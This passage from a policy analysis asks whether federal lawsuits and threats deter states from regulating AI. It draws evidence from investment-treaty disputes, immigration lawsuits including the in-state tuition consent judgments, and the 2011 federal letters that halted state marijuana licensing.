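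Even when a bill fails publicly, the cause may be unclear. Canada banned the gasoline additive MMT, then lifted the ban after the additive's American maker, Ethyl, filed a claim. Rao points to evidence that Canada lifted it because a domestic trade panel had ruled against it, though commentators often cite this as a clear case of chill. The same ambiguity is common in the states, where a governor who vetoes an AI bill and mentions the risk of a federal lawsuit may simply have agreed with the companies that opposed it.

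Measurement is also difficult because federal lawyers choose their targets. If they mostly threaten states that regulate AI heavily, those states will probably go on passing more AI laws than the rest, and a careless comparison would make threats appear to encourage regulation. If they prefer states whose officials already want to retreat, the comparison could exaggerate how much threats deter regulation. Colorado's governor disliked the AI Act that the Justice Department attacked, so the act's repeal may overstate what the same pressure would achieve in California.

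Researchers can also introduce bias through the cases they choose. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill*, argue that researchers often seem to have picked their case studies because they had already seen a government back down. Governments and investors both have reasons to keep such retreats quiet, so those that become known are probably the extreme ones. It is also hard to tell a government that considered a threat and ignored it from one that never thought about it.

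### What good evidence would look like

A threat can't have caused a retreat that came before it, which rules out a federal threat as the cause of Colorado's 2025 postponement of its AI Act. The evidence is stronger if a bill was advancing normally until the threat arrived, and stronger still if it revived once the threat ended. New Zealand planned plain packaging for cigarettes while Philip Morris was suing Australia over its plain packaging law. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would have to "manage some legal risks," and it did not pass the law until September 2016, after Australia had won. The delay, the stated reason and the revival all suggest that the lawsuit against Australia held up New Zealand's law.

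Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the threat, which is difficult when the president has threatened every state at once. They can still compare states that had more to lose with states that had less. Useful measures of exposure include the amount of leftover broadband money a state hoped to receive and whether the president's party controls its legislature. Researchers can also compare AI bills with bills in the same legislature on subjects the administration has left alone. AI child safety bills are a poor comparison group because the Justice Department can still sue over them. Neighbors of a state that has been sued are also a poor comparison group, since the suit can worry them too.

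Successive versions of a bill can show which provisions a legislature removed. If it removed a duty that federal officials attacked but kept other costly duties, the federal threat is a plausible cause. Lobbying is more likely if it removed audits that companies opposed and no federal official mentioned. The two sets of objections often overlap, so in many cases the text alone will not show whether the threat or lobbying caused the change.

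Officials' statements can help to fill the gap. In 2020, Peru's parliament suspended highway tolls during the pandemic, and foreign-owned toll companies threatened claims. The government then asked Peru's Constitutional Court to void the law, and the economy minister said openly that the purpose was to avoid arbitration. The court struck the law down. Few cases are that explicit. A legislator who never liked a bill can blame the federal government for its failure, and one who gave in to a threat may deny having felt any pressure. Private legal advice, emails, and admissions that embarrass the person making them would be better evidence than speeches.

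### What the investment-treaty studies found

A company that expects to lose a case can still profit if other countries delay their rules while it is pending. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) treated the governments' victories in both Philip Morris disputes as proof that regulatory chill was a myth. Tienhaara objects that the arbitrators dismissed the Australian case on jurisdiction, without ruling on the packaging law, and that the years of waiting mattered more than the result.

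Moehlecke (2019), in *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes*, tested this by comparing anti-smoking policies that companies had challenged with related policies that they had not. The disputes delayed the spread of two challenged policies and had no effect on the others. In a later review, Moehlecke and Wellhausen add that the effect on countries outside the dispute did not last long, although it lasted longer in developing countries. The design is persuasive because the unchallenged policies act as a control. If governments had lost interest in fighting smoking, or if the tobacco lobby had become stronger everywhere, those policies should have slowed too. The design cannot rule out that companies lobbied harder against the policies they challenged.

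Berge and Berger looked for a broader effect in a 2019 working paper covering 855 claims against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017. They classed 133 of the claims as environmental. They counted each country's new environmental laws, regulations and policies every year and tested whether the count fell when more claims were pending or after the country had lost one. They compared each country with itself over time, allowed for the worldwide growth in environmental rules, and controlled for factors such as population and democracy.

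Berge and Berger found no overall chill from pending or lost claims. But pending claims were associated with fewer new rules in the seven countries with very capable bureaucracies, including the United States, Canada and Germany, and with more new rules in countries with weak bureaucracies. Berge and Berger had expected capable governments to slow down, because such governments notice legal risks and stop to assess them. They suggest that some chill may just be sensible risk management. They had not expected the increase in countries with weak bureaucracies, which they call "regulatory heating." In the published version, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation* (Berge and Berger 2021), claims still had a more negative relationship with regulation in high-capacity countries.

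These results conflict less with Moehlecke's than they seem to. A delay to one or two policies would barely change a count of all environmental rules. The count also weights every rule equally, so replacing a strict law with a weak one would not change it. And because the study compares each country only with its own past, it would miss cases where a claim against one country deterred neighboring countries from regulating.

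Maffett, Milone and Rao (2025), in *The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations*, used share prices instead of counting rules. When an investor challenged a regulation that affected a whole industry, share prices in that industry rose significantly. They rose even for domestic firms without ready access to ISDS, which could not expect damages of their own, so shareholders probably expected less regulation. The effect was concentrated in developed countries, in line with Berge and Berger's results. This method can detect the deterrence of rules that nobody drafted, but it measures investors' expectations rather than what governments did.

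Like the capable governments in these studies, American states have lawyers who will notice a federal threat and want time to study it, so pauses during pending cases are fairly likely. The size of the effect is harder to predict from these studies, because a country that loses an ISDS case pays compensation and can keep its regulation, whereas a state that loses to the Justice Department can no longer enforce its law. The federal government can also withhold grants, something a foreign investor cannot do.

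Moehlecke's design can still be applied to AI bills. If federal lawsuits are deterring states, bills resembling Colorado's original act should have slowed more since the Justice Department intervened there than bills resembling laws it has not challenged, such as SB 53. The gap should also shrink if courts rule for the states or the administration stops suing.

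## Immigration: federal lawsuits against state laws

Presidents of both parties have sued states over immigration laws, so these cases can show whether federal threats work better on a president's allies than on his opponents. Barack Obama and Joe Biden sued Republican states that wanted their own police to arrest unauthorized immigrants. Donald Trump has sued Democratic states that refuse to help federal agents, and states of both parties that let unauthorized immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The president's opponents usually passed their laws anyway and defended them in court. In the tuition cases, several states run by Trump's allies agreed to give up their laws the day he sued.

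### Arizona's SB 1070 and its copies

Arizona Governor Jan Brewer signed SB 1070 on April 23, 2010. According to Justia's summary of *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the law made it a state crime to break federal alien registration rules or to seek work as an unauthorized immigrant. It let police arrest people without a warrant if there was probable cause to think they had committed a deportable offense. It also required officers, in some circumstances, to try to check the immigration status of people they stopped.

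The Justice Department sued over Arizona's SB 1070 in July. Obama had just warned of "a patchwork of local immigration rules," according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Focus Remains on Arizona as Justice Department Files Lawsuit against SB 1070*. Trump's complaint about state AI laws is similar. On July 28 a federal judge blocked all four provisions, according to *State Omnibus Immigration Legislation and Legal Challenges* (Morse, Carter and colleagues, 2012), a survey published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracks state bills.

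The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank, had predicted that other states would copy the law if it survived in court. Five states copied it while the injunction was in force: Utah in March 2011, Indiana and Georgia in May, and Alabama and South Carolina in June. One reason was the November 2010 election, which gave Republicans large majorities in several legislatures (UnidosUS, *A look at SB 1070*, 2011). No state had passed a copy in 2010, but this is weak evidence that the lawsuit deterred states, since most legislatures had finished their sessions by the time the Justice Department sued.

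Many more states rejected such bills. *National Copycat Landscape* (2012), a state-by-state record by the National Council of La Raza (NCLR), a Latino civil rights group later renamed UnidosUS, shows that 34 states had proposed similar bills and 29 had declined to advance them. A Kentucky bill died after an official estimate that it would cost $89 million a year, and a Louisiana sponsor withdrew a bill that would have cost $11 million. In other states, police chiefs, churches or business groups objected. None of the entries lists the federal lawsuit as the reason. NCLR opposed the laws and had a motive to credit local campaigners, but an Associated Press review, reposted in Immigration Reform Issues' *Immigration Measures Fail* (2011), also attributed the failures largely to budget crises and business opposition.

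The federal government sued three of the five states that copied Arizona's law: Alabama, South Carolina and Utah. Private plaintiffs challenged the Georgia and Indiana laws and persuaded judges to block parts of them days before they took effect. In September 2011 a judge blocked four sections of Alabama's law but let six others go ahead. Appeals judges stopped two of those in October and two more the following March, so the state was able to enforce some rules for months before losing them.

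### The pause before the Supreme Court ruling

After the Supreme Court agreed in December 2011 to hear Arizona's appeal, fewer states tried to copy its immigration law. According to NCSL's *2012 Immigration-Related Laws and Resolutions in the States* (2012), legislators in 30 states introduced more than 50 Arizona-style bills in 2011, but legislators in only five states introduced any in the first half of 2012, and none of those passed. John Watkins, a Virginia state senator who co-chaired NCSL's immigration task force, said that states "took a bit of a pause" while they waited for the Court, according to Colorlines' *State Legislatures Passed 20% Fewer Immigration Laws in 2012*.

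The Supreme Court case probably did more than the first injunction to discourage other states from passing similar laws. The injunction bound only Arizona, but the Court's ruling would bind every state and would come within about six months, so a state lost little by waiting. By then, judges had also blocked at least part of every copy of Arizona's law, so legislators could no longer hope that a slightly different version would survive in court.

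NCSL's yearly totals barely show this pause. They cover every kind of immigration law, including laws on English classes, driver's licenses and sex offender registries. The totals for the first two years in the table below come from American City & County's *States passed record number of immigration laws in 2010*, the next two from beSpacific's *2011 Immigration-Related Laws and Resolutions in the States* and its follow-up, and the last from Francis (2014), *State Immigration Laws Spiked in 2013 After Lull in 2012*.

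| Year | Laws | Resolutions | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 202 | 131 | Before SB 1070 |
| 2010 | 208 | 138 | Arizona passes SB 1070; federal suit and injunction |
| 2011 | 197 | 109 | Five states copy it |
| 2012 | 156 | 111 | Supreme Court case and ruling |
| 2013 | 184 | 253 | First year after the ruling |

The number of state immigration laws fell in 2012 partly because Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even years. But the total was also 25 percent lower than in 2010, when the same four states were out of session. Ann Morse, who directed NCSL's immigration project, said in NCSL's *2012 Immigration-Related Laws and Resolutions in the States* (2013) that budget and redistricting debates had also slowed states, though she called the Supreme Court case the most important cause.

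Laws on E-Verify, the federal system employers use to confirm that new hires may work in the United States, offer a check on that judgment. In May 2011 the Supreme Court upheld an Arizona law requiring all employers to use it, so other states could copy that law with little legal risk. Only Alabama followed with a mandate on all employers, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *As Congress Tackles Immigration Legislation, State Lawmakers Retreat from Strict Measures*. The number of narrower E-Verify laws fell from ten in 2011 to three in 2012, though the real fall may have been smaller, since NCSL found six states legislating on E-Verify in the first half of 2012 alone. The decline of a type of law that the Court had approved suggests that legislators were losing interest for reasons other than lawsuits. In November 2011, for example, Arizona voters recalled Russell Pearce, the state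 senator who championed SB 1070.

On June 25, 2012, the Court struck down three of the four provisions but let Arizona keep the status checks, at least until someone could show harm from the way police carried them out. Other states were therefore free to copy the checks, but a year later the Migration Policy Institute found that Arizona-style legislation had all but halted. Colorado had repealed parts of its own 2006 enforcement law, and the number of states that allowed unauthorized immigrants to get driver's licenses had doubled. Legislators had seen what the litigation cost, but they had also seen Latino voters help re-elect Obama in 2012. The ruling explains why states stopped copying the three void provisions, since they were complying with a court rather than being deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, but it doesn't explain why they also lost interest in the status checks.

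### The 2024 copies of Texas's SB 4

Republican states again tried to enforce immigration rules themselves under Biden. In December 2023 Texas governor Greg Abbott signed SB 4, which made illegal entry from a foreign country a state crime and let state judges order people to return to Mexico. The Justice Department sued on January 3, 2024, and a federal judge blocked the law on February 29. On March 19 the Supreme Court allowed it to take effect, but an appeals court blocked it again that night.

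Iowa legislators gave final approval to a similar bill on the same day as those two orders. Governor Kim Reynolds signed it in April, and Oklahoma's governor signed another at the end of that month. The Justice Department sued both states in May, and judges blocked both laws in June, just before they were due to take effect. As in 2011, a federal suit against the first state and an injunction had not stopped other states from passing similar laws.

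Louisiana was more careful, making its June 2024 law take effect only if the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law or a constitutional amendment gave states more power over the border. This is a clear case of chill by delay, because the legislature wrote its worry about the courts into the text. It also shows how a legislature can get most of the political credit for a law without risking a lawsuit.

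The governors in all these states were Republicans who had campaigned against Biden's border policy, so a suit from his administration did them little political harm and offered a political reward. Biden had not threatened their grants either. The decision model would therefore predict defiance.

Trump's Justice Department dropped the three suits in March 2025. Florida had passed its own version of the laws in February. The state laws remained at legal risk because immigrants and advocacy groups continued the litigation or filed new cases, and a federal judge blocked Florida's law in April. Similarly, a state AI law that a company has challenged would remain at risk even under a president who supported it.

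### Laws that limit help to immigration agents

Several Democratic states have taken the opposite approach and limited how much their police help with immigration enforcement. Their laws typically bar jails from holding people past their release date for immigration agents to collect, or bar officers from asking about immigration status. Opponents call these places "sanctuary" jurisdictions.

In March 2018 the first Trump administration sued California over three state laws on immigration enforcement. The most important, SB 54, limited what local police could do for immigration agents. That July a federal judge refused to block SB 54, and an appeals court agreed in April 2019. The appeals court accepted that the law could make federal enforcement harder, but held that the anticommandeering rule gives a state the right to refuse its help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

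The trial judge did block part of another California law, which restricted what private employers could voluntarily do for immigration agents. The anticommandeering rule protects a state's choices about its own staff, but most of the disputed AI laws regulate private companies. A state defending SB 53 or a chatbot law in court therefore can't rely on California's victory.

Other Democratic states also limited cooperation with federal immigration enforcement while the California case was pending. New Jersey's attorney general did so in November 2018, and Colorado and Washington passed laws in the spring of 2019. All three acted after the trial judge had sided with California, so the early ruling may have encouraged them.

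Trump's second administration sued Illinois, Cook County and Chicago in February 2025. A judge dismissed that case in July, again because the state may decline to help enforce federal immigration law. The Justice Department also sued Los Angeles, New York City, Boston and Minnesota, among others. In October 2026 it sued Maryland over laws that bar federal officers from wearing masks and require them to show identification, according to the Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation*. Maryland is in a weaker position than Illinois was because it is giving orders to federal officers as well as its own.

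### Threats to cut off money

In January 2017 Trump also ordered officials to withhold federal money from sanctuary jurisdictions. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the order in April, and an appeals court agreed in 2018 that a president may not withhold money over conditions that Congress never approved. The Justice Department separately required cities that wanted police grants to cooperate with immigration agents. Appeals courts in Chicago and Philadelphia ruled against those conditions, but one in New York upheld them in 2020. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement, because the Biden administration dropped the conditions.

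The threats returned in 2025, and in April the same San Francisco judge blocked enforcement of new orders against the cities and counties that had sued. In August he extended the protection to others, including Chicago and Los Angeles. The November ruling against immigration conditions on transportation grants rested on similar reasoning. These decisions make it likely that a court would reject a broad AI condition on unrelated grants. They would help states less in a dispute over the leftover broadband money, because Congress made the agency's decisions in that program unusually hard to overturn.

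Lawsuits take time, and Miami-Dade County did not wait for a ruling on Trump's order. On January 26, 2017, the day after Trump signed it, Mayor Carlos Giménez told the county's jails to start honoring requests from immigration agents to hold people. The county commission backed him in February. The judge ruled against the order two months later, so the county had changed its policy because of a threat that was probably unlawful.

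In July 2025, after a warning letter from the Justice Department, Louisville's Democratic mayor, Craig Greenberg, agreed that the city jail would again hold people for up to 48 hours for immigration agents. He cited the danger of larger raids and the threat to federal grants. The San Francisco injunction, issued three months earlier, protected only the places that had joined the lawsuit. Greenberg also had few allies at the state level, since Kentucky's Republican legislature was hostile to sanctuary policies.

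In August 2025 the Justice Department listed 12 states, the District of Columbia, four counties and 18 cities as sanctuaries, and most of them held out at first. Nevada, one of only two listed states with a Republican governor, signed a cooperation agreement the next month. Counting only the listed places makes resistance look more common than it was, because Louisville had already left the group when the department compiled the list. The main holdouts were large Democratic jurisdictions with legal staff, supportive voters and a record of winning such cases.

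### In-state tuition

The tuition cases concern a different kind of law, which many states had applied for years without trouble. Texas began charging some unauthorized immigrants the resident tuition rate in 2001, and Republican and Democratic states followed. According to MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal defense group that opposes the suits, no earlier administration had challenged such laws. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to stop enforcement of unlawful state policies that favor immigrants over citizens. The order specifically named in-state tuition, as the Justice Department (2025) noted in its complaint against Minnesota.

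Here, unlike with AI, the administration could cite a federal statute. A 1996 law bars people who are not lawfully in the country from getting a college benefit "on the basis of residence" unless U.S. citizens can get it no matter where they live. States had tried to comply by basing in-state tuition on attendance at a local high school, so a citizen who went to high school in Minnesota and then moved to Iowa can also qualify in Minnesota. The Justice Department argued that these laws still gave unauthorized immigrants a discount that most citizens from other states could not get.

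On June 4, 2025, the department sued Texas. The state asked the court to side with the federal government, and Judge Reed O'Connor blocked the law the same day (Texas Tribune, 2025). The Economic Policy Institute, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the case went from suit to settlement in six hours. None of the roughly 20,000 students who qualified under the law had a chance to be heard first. Several people and groups later asked to join the case to defend the law. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the court refused because it had already decided that federal law overrode the Texas law, which left them without a plausible claim.

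Texas legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to change the law, and CBS News noted that the state senate had advanced a bill only the month before. In Kentucky, a Republican bill to end the state's tuition policy had stalled in 2025. The attorney general, Russell Coleman, then told Inside Higher Ed that his office would support the federal suit against the policy. In both states, a federal suit gave officials a result they had not been able to get from the legislature.

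The department used the same method in other states. Oklahoma agreed to a consent judgment in August 2025. Nebraska filed a joint proposal with the Justice Department immediately after the department sued in April 2026, and Governor Jim Pillen praised the "tremendous partnership," according to Nebraska Public Media's *Facing lawsuit from DOJ, Nebraska looks to end in-state tuition* (2026). Kansas also settled on the day of the complaint, according to the Justice Department's *The Department of Justice Reaches a Proposed Consent Decree with Kansas*. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, had helped write SB 1070.

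By late August 2026 the administration had sued 21 states over in-state tuition for immigrants, and courts had struck down five of the laws, according to States Newsroom's *US Justice Department challenges 4 more states over in-state tuition for immigrants* (2026). Of those five states, only Illinois had defended its law. Suits against Arkansas, Hawaii, Utah and the District of Columbia brought the total to 25 in September, and Sanchez (2026), in *Federal Judge Backs Virginia in Tuition Equity Case*, counted 26 by early October. By then, courts had ruled on the law in at least eight of the cases.

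| State | What its officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Agreed with the suit | Law blocked the same day, June 2025 |
| Kentucky | Agreed with the suit | Policy struck down |
| Oklahoma | Agreed with the suit | Consent judgment, August 2025 |
| Nebraska | Agreed with the suit | Law struck down, June 2026 |
| Kansas | Agreed with the suit | Law blocked, September 2026 |
| Illinois | Fought | Lost, July 2026 |
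| Minnesota | Fought | Won, March 2026 |
| Virginia | Agreed, then fought after an election | Won, October 2026 |

The states that cooperated with the Justice Department lost every time, and two of the three that ended up fighting won. The statutes differ in their wording, so some of the cooperating states might have lost anyway. Virginia comes close to a controlled experiment because the law, the judge and the federal claim stayed the same while an election determined whether anyone would make the winning argument. After the Justice Department sued in late 2025, the state's Republican leaders agreed to end in-state tuition for undocumented students. Newly elected Democrats took office before the judge could approve the deal and reversed the state's position. Judge Robert Payne, a Republican appointee, then threw out the case, reasoning that Virginia also offered the resident rate to some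 out-of-state citizens, such as the children of certain service members. The Justice Department is likely to appeal, according to *Undocumented students still eligible for in-state tuition after federal court ruling* (Pitchon, 2026).

The threat of a lawsuit alone seems to have led few states to repeal their laws. Other states could see in June 2025 what had happened to Texas, but New York, Oregon, Washington, Arizona and others, including Republican-run Arkansas and Utah, still had their laws when the department sued them more than a year later. Some states may have repealed their laws to avoid a lawsuit, and a count of lawsuits would miss them. But the department apparently still had to sue over each of more than two dozen laws. Higher Ed Dive reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signaled the department would continue until none were left.

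Sanchez reports that about 180,000 unauthorized immigrants attend college in states that have stopped offering them resident tuition, and another 210,000 in states that are defending lawsuits. Together, the two groups make up nearly three-quarters of unauthorized immigrants in college nationwide.

### When state officials welcome the suit

Texas did not end its tuition law out of fear, and its attorney general, Ken Paxton, claimed credit for the outcome. The case therefore falls outside the definition of chill, even though a federal lawsuit ended the law without a contest. Counting such cases as chill would exaggerate how far federal pressure can change state officials' minds, but excluding them would miss the quickest way the administration has found to remove a state law.

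Using consent judgments this way also shifts power within a state. Repealing a state law normally takes a vote of the legislature, and the governor can veto the repeal. A consent judgment lets an attorney general, with the federal government's help, end a law that the legislature chose to keep. Virginia avoided this outcome only because the judge had not yet signed the judgment.

An AI law is open to the same treatment wherever the officials who must defend it dislike it. Without a statute like the 1996 law on college benefits, the Justice Department would have a weaker claim than in the tuition cases, but that matters less when neither side points it out to the judge. Outsiders could ask to defend the law, but they would have to show a stake in the case. The Texas students faced higher tuition and still were not allowed to intervene. A law on catastrophic AI risks protects the public in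 general, so anyone who wanted to defend it would find it harder to show a personal loss.

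## Marijuana: threats to prosecute state employees and businesses

The Justice Department has threatened the state employees who would issue marijuana licenses, the growers and shop owners who would hold them, and the landlords who would rent to them, but it has never sued a state to overturn a legalization law. In 2011, letters from federal prosecutors led Washington State's governor to veto a licensing system and helped halt dispensary programs in Rhode Island, Arizona and, early the next year, Delaware. Legalization still spread, and eighteen months after the veto, Washington's voters approved licensed sales to all adults.

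### Why the threats fell on people

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes it a federal crime to grow, sell or possess marijuana without federal permission, even where state law allows it. But the anticommandeering rule prevents Congress from making a state keep its own ban, and state and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests. In *On the Limits of Supremacy* (2009), Mikos, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued that Congress could not preempt state laws permitting medical use and that those laws already governed in practice in thirteen states.

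A state that licenses marijuana sellers is more exposed to federal legal threats than one that only stops arresting people. The 1970 Controlled Substances Act overrides state law only where there is a "positive conflict" between them. In Reason's *Even the Supreme Court's Super-Elastic Commerce Clause*, Mikos explains that such a conflict arises when a state breaks the federal law itself or requires others to break it. Declining to punish growers does neither. Issuing licenses for commercial growing is harder to classify, and an employee who signs a license could be accused by prosecutors of helping to commit a federal crime.

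Federal officials can also put pressure on a dispensary's landlord and bank. They can seize the building and charge the bank with money laundering for handling the dispensary's income. The tax code denies ordinary business deductions to companies that sell the most strictly controlled drugs. None of these measures requires a court to rule against the state's law.

### The 2011 letters and Washington's veto

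In October 2009, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden issued a memo advising federal prosecutors not to focus on patients and caregivers who clearly complied with state medical marijuana laws. Some states took the memo to mean that they could license suppliers. Delaware's health secretary, Rita Landgraf, said that legislators had based their 2011 law on it, according to WHYY's *State agency trying to resuscitate Delaware's busted medical marijuana law*. In spring 2011, U.S. attorneys, who lead federal prosecutions in each district, began warning states against that interpretation. NORML's *Washington* (2011) lists Arizona, Colorado, Washington, Rhode Island and Vermont among the states whose officials received letters.

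Washington had allowed medical use since 1998 but did not license anyone to sell the drug. Under Senate Bill 5073, two state departments would have licensed growers, processors and dispensaries. According to Inlander's *Squashed*, many people expected the bill to become law easily until April 5, when U.S. Attorney Michael Ormsby warned Spokane landlords that they could be prosecuted and lose their property if they rented to dispensaries. Ormsby called the timing a coincidence.

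Governor Christine Gregoire, a Democrat, then asked the Justice Department for its opinion of the bill. According to Peninsula Daily News' *Gregoire may veto medical marijuana bill*, Ormsby and his Seattle counterpart, Jenny Durkan, replied a day later that the department could take civil and criminal action against growers and dispensaries. Gregoire said on April 15 that she would not sign the bill, but legislators sent it to her. Federal agents raided several Spokane dispensaries on April 28. The next day she vetoed 36 sections of it.

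Twenty-three of those sections set up the licensing system. Gregoire (2011) wrote in her veto message that "no state employee should be required to violate federal criminal law" to do a state job. She reasoned that patients could weigh the risk of prosecution for themselves, and she kept the sections that let them grow marijuana at home or in shared "collective gardens." She also struck some sections, such as a rule on patients from other states, for unrelated reasons.

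This is strong evidence that the threat had a chilling effect. The bill was advancing until the prosecutors stepped in, Gregoire gave her reason in writing, and she removed the part they had attacked but kept much of the rest. However, she had invited the letter, as a governor looking for an excuse might do. The state workers' union also wanted a veto, according to Media Awareness Project's *Gregoire Vetoes Bill but Vows to Push Feds on Medical Marijuana*, but it cited the same letter.

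Many people thought the threat was empty. Hugh Spitzer, who taught law at the University of Washington, called it "federal bullying" in a letter to Gregoire and said he had never heard of federal prosecutors charging a state employee over official duties, according to HuffPost's *Chris Gregoire, Washington Governor, Vetoes Critical Parts Of Medical Marijuana Bill*. But even a very unlikely prosecution can deter a governor, because a licensing clerk could personally go to prison, whereas taxpayers share the cost of a Justice Department lawsuit against the state.

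State employees who enforce AI laws do not face this threat of federal prosecution, because no federal statute makes it a crime to regulate AI. Companies are more exposed, since the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on deception threatens them for complying with some state laws, much as the 2011 letters threatened dispensaries that followed state rules.

The sponsor of the Washington bill tried again in a special session that year, but Reason's *Washington Medical Marijuana Bill Dead for Now* reports that the legislature ran out of time.

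### Halts in Rhode Island, Delaware and Arizona

Rhode Island authorized dispensaries, which it called compassion centers, in 2009 and had chosen three operators by early 2011. Governor Lincoln Chafee, an independent, received U.S. Attorney Peter Neronha's letter on April 29. Within days he put the program on hold, saying that the centers and their landlords and financiers were "potential targets," according to GoLocalProv's *Chafee Halts Compassion Center Openings*. The state then had 3,459 registered patients.

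Chafee and the legislature restarted the program in May 2012 with smaller centers. Marijuana Policy Project's *Compassion Center Legislation Enacted in Rhode Island* describes a limit of 150 plants per center, at most 99 of them mature. The project, which campaigns for legalization, says that Chafee feared larger centers would provoke Neronha. Federal officials made no promise in return. On the day the state senate passed the compromise, Neronha said in a U.S. Department of Justice (2012) release that the department's position had not changed and that commercial growers could still lose their real estate. The first center opened in April 2013.

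In Delaware, Governor Jack Markell signed a law in 2011 that called for three marijuana centers. U.S. Attorney Charles Oberly later wrote that state employees carrying it out were "not immune from liability." Markell stopped work on the centers in February 2012, saying he would not put state employees "in legal jeopardy," according to Delaware News (2012). He restarted the program in August 2013 with a single center, citing changes in Rhode Island and New Jersey, according to Delmarva Public Media (2013). Scaled-back programs had spread from state to state, as policies often do.

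Two weeks after Markell's announcement, the Justice Department relaxed its policy, but Delaware kept the smaller program it had adopted in response to the threat of federal prosecution. According to Marijuana Policy Project's *Delaware Governor Needs to Ease Plant Limits* (2013), the new federal guidance had made the state's 150-plant limit unnecessary.

Arizona's voters approved medical marijuana in November 2010. Governor Jan Brewer, a Republican who had opposed the measure, suspended licensing of dispensaries in May 2011 after a letter from the U.S. attorney. She also asked a federal court to decide whether state employees were safe from prosecution. Brewer was not easily intimidated by the federal government, which she was already fighting over SB 1070, an immigration law she had signed a year earlier. The threat may have given her a reason to delay a law she disliked. According to the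 ACLU, which opposed her suit, Arizona's former top federal prosecutor had said publicly that the government did not intend to target people who implemented the marijuana law.

Judge Susan Bolton dismissed the suit on January 4, 2012. She found no history of such prosecutions and no "genuine threat of imminent prosecution," according to Phoenix New Times. On January 13, Brewer told the health department to resume licensing once a separate state case over its rules ended. That month a state judge ruled that Arizona had no right to delay further, because voters had wanted the law running within 120 days, according to The State Press' *Arizona Medical Marijuana Act moves forward following recent court rulings* (2012).

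| State | What stopped | How long | What restarted it | First licensed outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Licensing bill, April 2011 | 18 months | Ballot initiative, November 2012 | July 2014 |
| Rhode Island | Three centers, May 2011 | About a year | Law with smaller centers | April 2013 |
| Delaware | Three centers, February 2012 | 18 months | Governor's plan for one center | June 2015 |
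| Arizona | Dispensary licensing, May 2011 | Under 8 months | Lost lawsuit | December 2012 |

Colorado and Vermont went ahead despite similar letters. Colorado kept licensing its dispensaries, and in June 2011 Vermont's governor signed a law authorizing them. The governors' parties do not explain the difference. In the decision model, a threat should deter the president's allies more than his opponents. But under Barack Obama, the governors who went ahead were Democrats, and those who backed down were two Democrats, an independent and a Republican. A threat of criminal charges probably brings a governor less partisan reward than a lawsuit does, because the person at risk is an employee and not the governor.

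### Supply without licenses

Medical use continued after the states halted licensing. In Arizona, thousands of people had state permits but no legal source of marijuana except plants they grew themselves, according to Arizoneout (2012), a local blog. Storefronts in Washington used the collective garden rules to operate without state licenses until a 2015 law required them to join the licensed system or close. Delaware gave nearly 40 patients cards that let them possess marijuana, but they had nowhere to buy it, according to WHYY's *Delaware reboots medical marijuana program*.

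Pete Holmes, then Seattle's city attorney, predicted after Gregoire's veto that many patients would keep buying from drug dealers. Holmes favored licensing, and his prediction did not measure what patients actually did. Still, the veto blocked a system of state oversight without banning the supply. Federal officials could reply that licensed dispensaries would have increased large-scale growing, and that Rhode Island and Delaware ended up with smaller centers because of the pressure. That defense works less well for Washington. An AI bill that dies leaves a similar gap, since companies keep selling the product without the duties the bill would have imposed.

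### The 2012 votes and the Cole memo

In November 2012, voters in Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana and told state agencies to license its sale. Gregoire had said that such work might expose state employees to prosecution, but a Washington governor cannot veto a ballot initiative. The Justice Department did not respond until August 29, 2013, when Deputy Attorney General James Cole advised prosecutors to concentrate on eight federal priorities, such as preventing sales to minors, profits for gangs and shipments to other states. Otherwise, they should generally leave enforcement to states that regulated the business strictly.

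The Cole memo made strict licensing a state's best protection from the federal threats that licensing had attracted in 2011. Cole gave part of the reason to a Senate committee in September 2013: a suit against a state's regulations might succeed, but it could leave marijuana legal with no state controls. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from implementing their medical marijuana laws, and it has renewed that provision in each budget cycle since.

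The first eight states to legalize recreational marijuana all did so by ballot initiative. Initiatives avoid the stage at which threats usually work, because a lobbyist cannot privately warn every voter about a lawsuit and a governor cannot quietly let the measure die. But they also bypass legislators who dislike marijuana, so their success does not show how many legislators feared the federal government. Only about half the states allow citizens to propose laws this way, and a governor can still delay a measure after it passes, as happened in Arizona. The vote did help supporters there, because the state judge relied on what voters had intended.

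### Nebraska and Oklahoma's suit

In December 2014 Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to strike down Colorado's licensing system, complaining that marijuana was crossing their borders. Lawyers who supported them called Colorado's law "full-scale defiance" of the federal act. Under Mikos's reading of "positive conflict," the two states had a narrower argument against Colorado's role in licensing, but winning on it could not have forced Colorado to ban the drug again. The Obama administration urged the Court not to take the case, and in March 2016 the Court declined it, with two justices dissenting. This left open whether federal law overrides state licensing.

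### The memo's withdrawal and Vermont's law

Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memo on January 4, 2018, and left federal prosecutors in each district to decide which cases to bring. Vermont's House of Representatives voted the same day to legalize marijuana, and Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, signed the bill on January 22. Vermont was the first state to legalize recreational use through its legislature.

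Vermont's law was less defiant than its timing suggests. It let adults possess small amounts and grow a few plants at home but did not allow sales, so it created no licensing staff or shops for prosecutors to threaten. Illinois offers better evidence because its legislature approved licensed recreational sales in 2019, when the Justice Department had still not restored the memo. By then, more than a year had passed without a federal campaign against licensed shops, so a legislator could reasonably treat the withdrawal as a bluff.

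### What the adoption studies found

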